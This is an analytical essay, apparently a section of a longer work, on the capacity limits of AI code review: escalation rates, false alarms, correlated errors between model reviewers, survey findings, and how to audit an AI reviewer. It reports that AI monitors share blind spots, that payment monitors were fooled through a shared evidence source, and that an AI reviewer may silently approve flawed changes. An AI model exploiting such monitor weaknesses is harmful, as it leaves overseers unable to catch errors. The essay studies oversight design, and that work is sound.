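Ranking by risk changes which items a reviewer checks, but the reviewer in the example can still check only 24 a day. A team can also hand the checking to software, a step that has no counterpart in predation. An AI reviewer checks every item, passes the ones it classifies as acceptable and escalates the rest to a person.

AI reviewers have a handling time too. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the best one took 9.8 minutes per pull request, so one copy running around the clock could check 147 a day. But a company can run as many copies as it is willing to pay for. Checking 10,000 pull requests a day would take 68 copies and cost about $30,000. Smaller changes cost far less. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked short patches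 for about nine cents per review. The number of AI reviewers can therefore grow as fast as the output, and the limit becomes how many escalations people can handle.

### How much an AI reviewer can escalate

Let φ be the escalation rate, the share of items that the AI reviewer passes on to a person. People then receive φN items a day each, and they can handle them all only while

φNh ≤ 1

With handling time fixed, ten times the volume needs a tenth of the escalation rate.

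The escalation rate depends on how common bad items are and how well the AI reviewer recognises them. If a share e of items is bad, and the AI reviewer flags a share c of the bad ones and a share q of the good ones, then

φ = ec + (1 − e)q

Suppose 1,000 items arrive each day for one person, 2% of them are bad, and the AI reviewer flags 90% of the bad items and 5% of the good ones. It misses two bad items and escalates 67 items, including 49 false alarms, but the person can check only 24.

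| Volume per day | Good items flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Escalations | Bad items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 67 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 18 | 6 | 24 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 180 | 490 | 670 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 180 | 59 | 239 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 180 | 0 | 180 | 20 |

At 1,000 items, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% for the person to keep up. At 10,000 items, the person could not keep up even with no false alarms, because the true alarms alone come to 180 a day.

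The AI reviewer still increases the number of items one person could keep up with from 24 a day to 358. But this fifteenfold gain comes only once, and output that doubled every year would use it up in a little under four years. An AI reviewer that never raised a false alarm would increase the limit to 1,333 items a day.

Better coding agents would reduce the person's workload less than one might expect. If only 0.2% of the 1,000 items were bad, the AI reviewer would still escalate 52 a day, because nearly all the false alarms would remain. Only one in 29 escalated items would be bad, and people who rarely find anything wrong tend to check less carefully.

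When escalations exceed the ceiling, the team can either hold the extra ones, in which case the backlog in the example grows by 43 a day, or let them through unread. Even if it lets them through, the person catches many more bad items than without the AI reviewer, because a random 24 of the 67 flagged items would include about 6.4 bad ones, compared with 0.5 in a random 24 of all 1,000. This assumes the person reads each item as carefully as before, although reviewers may tire when escalations are frequent.

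### Catch rates and false alarms in tests

The AI reviewer in the example is better than some that researchers have tested. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the results classed 55 as wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. Across all nine combinations of model and setting, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. At those rates, the 1,000 items in the example would lead to about 92 escalations and 12 misses.

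More computing helped Opus catch wrong patches. It accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort, the best result of any setting. These patches were hard to catch because ordinary tests had already filtered out the obvious failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not require what the stricter test checks, so some of the misses may have been reasonable approvals.

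Yang and colleagues tested models on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were found only afterward. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, did so in 47.7%. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on two large company codebases, where bugs were less often visible in the changed lines.

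That test measured comments, and an AI reviewer that comments on every pull request doesn't lower the escalation rate. To save human time, it has to settle some items by itself. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per pull request. At most one or two would concern the known bug, though others may have been useful. If a person needed two minutes to judge each comment, six would take 12 minutes, nearly as long as the 15-minute check they were supposed to replace.

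### Why a second AI reviewer adds less than expected

A team could add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of bad items and their errors are independent, both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. Without independence, the calculation is different. Wang and colleagues write the chance that both miss an item as

Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ | M₁)

where the second term is the second reviewer's miss rate on the items that the first one missed. If the second overlooks everything the first overlooks, that term is 1 and the second reviewer adds nothing, however good its overall record.

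*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code is likely to miss errors made by a similar model. The two models learned from much the same data, and without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself. Billing code that ignores refunds may pass that check.

Several studies have measured how far AI models share their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A panel of k judges with average correlation ρ is worth

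k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which for these nine is about 2.2. Adding more judges raises this number towards 1/ρ, or about 2.6, and never past it. This is the curve of the disc equation again, with the number of judges in place of volume and ρ in place of handling time.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have been about 0.02%. Using models from different developers helped little, since the average correlation was 0.39 between those models and 0.44 between models from the same developer. People also share errors, though less than the models do, and Kohli estimated that ten human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

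Other tasks show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

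None of those tasks is code review, but one test of security review suggests something similar. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested several AI reviewers on 265 changes that introduced a security flaw. Grok 4.6 missed 58. Two reviewers of that quality with independent errors would both miss about 13, but every reviewer missed the same 23. Some flaws are probably hard to find, which is enough to make errors overlap even between models that have little else in common.

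The next table applies Kohli's average correlation to the example with 1,000 items a day, on the assumption that it holds for both misses and false alarms. The second AI reviewer then misses 45% of what the first one missed, instead of 10%.

| When an item goes to a person | Missed, independent errors | Escalated, independent errors | Missed, correlated errors | Escalated, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
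| One AI reviewer flags it | 2 | 67 | 2 | 67 |
| Either of two flags it | 0.2 | 115 | 0.9 | 96 |
| Both of two flag it | 3.8 | 19 | 3.1 | 38 |

If the reviewers' errors were independent, a team could stay below the ceiling of 24 by escalating only what both reviewers flagged, though it would have about two more misses a day. This doesn't work if their errors are correlated, because the reviewers then share too many false alarms.

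A model can catch some errors in review that it made while writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked to look for vulnerabilities in 89 pieces of their own code, all with proven security holes. They recognised 70 as vulnerable. A model that flagged everything would have scored higher, but the result suggests that a separate review by the same model can be worthwhile.

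An AI reviewer's misses may overlap less with a human's than with another AI's. In the data from Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 missed 36% of the bugs that people had missed and 20% of those they had caught, a correlation of about 0.17 between human and AI misses. Together they caught 82% of the bugs, close to the 86% expected if their errors were independent. The comparison is rough because the benchmark fixes the human catch rate at one half and collects the two groups of bugs differently.

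Giving the second reviewer different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which monitors that approve payments were reliably fooled only through a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4%. For code, a second reviewer could run new tests or read the customer's original request instead of reading the same changed lines as the first.

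### Whether AI review has lightened the load

Developers like AI review, but those who use it don't find it easier to keep up with pull requests. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for review. Most of those asked thought it had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. But none of the study's four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests, and people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not.

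The most likely explanation is that reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. The survey can't show how these reviewers would have coped without AI.

The survey does show some of the new work that AI review creates. Among respondents who had seen AI comments, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. More than half said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 28% said the feedback was hard or slow to verify at least that often. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

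AI review can also add to human reviewers' work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests. They tracked 689 maintainers of open-source projects before and after they started using the tool, and compared them with maintainers who had not yet started. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with 14% more comments on each, though the tool may have written some of those comments.

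Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. The disc equation assumes that reviewing does not affect volume, but here it apparently did. People may submit more when they expect quick feedback. Human-authored pull requests with Copilot's review merged slightly faster than pull requests without it, and automated ones merged more slowly. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules for tasks such as routine updates, so the results may not apply to AI coding agents.

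At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that got human comments fell as AI review spread. The data don't show whether AI review had made human comments unnecessary or people had run out of time to write them.

### How much human review a reliability target requires

A company may start from the share of results it needs to be right and ask how many of them people must review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. One kind of audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated how confident it was in its verdict, and verdicts below a chosen level of confidence would go to a person. If the AI is right in a share A of the cases it settles alone, and people are right in a share H of those they receive, the overall share of correct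 results is

R = (1 − φ)A + φH

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, an H of 90%. Two of the systems, Claude Sonnet 5 (72.5%) and GPT-5.4 (72.8%), were almost equally accurate without review. To qualify for a target of 76%, Sonnet 5 had to escalate 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 had to escalate 39.2%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. By the formula, the verdicts not escalated would have been right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

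At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. This is partly because the method added a safety margin of five percentage points when it set the confidence level. The margin raised the effective target to 90%, which is all the reviewers were assumed to achieve when they checked every case.

A reliability target sets the same minimum escalation rate at any volume, but the capacity condition requires the rate to fall as volume grows. With 15-minute checks and an escalation rate of 29.6%, one person can support 81 cases a day. Ten times as many cases would need ten times as many people, unless the AI became more accurate or its stated confidence more informative. Hurrying the checks would help only for a while, because it lowers H. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still qualify if people got only 68% of their cases right, while GPT-5.4's required at least 80.5%.

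### Who checks the AI reviewer

People who no longer check most items still have to judge how well the AI reviewer checks them. They can easily count its false alarms, because each one reaches a person, but its misses are among the items nobody looks at, and they get harder to find as the AI reviewer improves.

In the example, the AI reviewer passes 933 items a day, two of them bad. A person who checked these items at random and recognised every fault would need about 1,070 checks, or 45 days of full-time review, for a 90% chance of finding a bad one. If the AI reviewer caught only half of the bad items instead of 90%, the same chance would take 216 checks, or nine days. The person also has 67 escalations a day to handle, so a serious decline in the AI reviewer could go unnoticed for months.

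Planting known errors is much quicker. A team that planted 100 faulty items and saw the AI reviewer flag 90 would know the reviewer's catch rate to within about six percentage points, without using any of the person's checking time. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the same kind of model invents them. Bugs that customers report would be a useful supplement because they are real errors.

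Many companies don't seem to collect even that. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and gains if companies see review as a bottleneck. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production. Most respondents (74%) said a person always or usually verifies what the AI review tool flags, which guards against false alarms but not against defects the tool misses. And 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

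### Whether AI should replace human review

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should take over inspection from people. Some companies already work this way. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans." The guidelines of the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP, however, require human review of every pull request.

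The case for AI review rests on scale. Hiring, practice and batching raise human capacity, but they can't keep pace with output that doubles every year, whereas computing power might. One person facing 1,000 items a day without help would check about one bad item every two days. An AI reviewer that matched the mediocre average in Shen and colleagues' test would flag eight bad items a day. Human review is also a weak standard, since people had let through half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and AI reviewers are improving quickly.

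The objection is that human checking is then only nominal. In the example, a person checks at most 24 of the 1,000 items and has no part in deciding on the 933 that the AI reviewer passes. *The End of Code Review* concedes that writer and reviewer may have the same blind spots, and that an AI may silently approve a change where an unsure person would speak up. Review also keeps people familiar with the product. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees was reluctant to automate it fully for that reason, a concern that applies whatever the AI reviewer's catch rate.

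The case for using AI review to catch errors is stronger when nobody would otherwise read the item. Its approvals still don't count as human approvals. A company like the one in the example could truthfully report that it reviews 100% of its output, but it should also report that people checked 2.4% of it.
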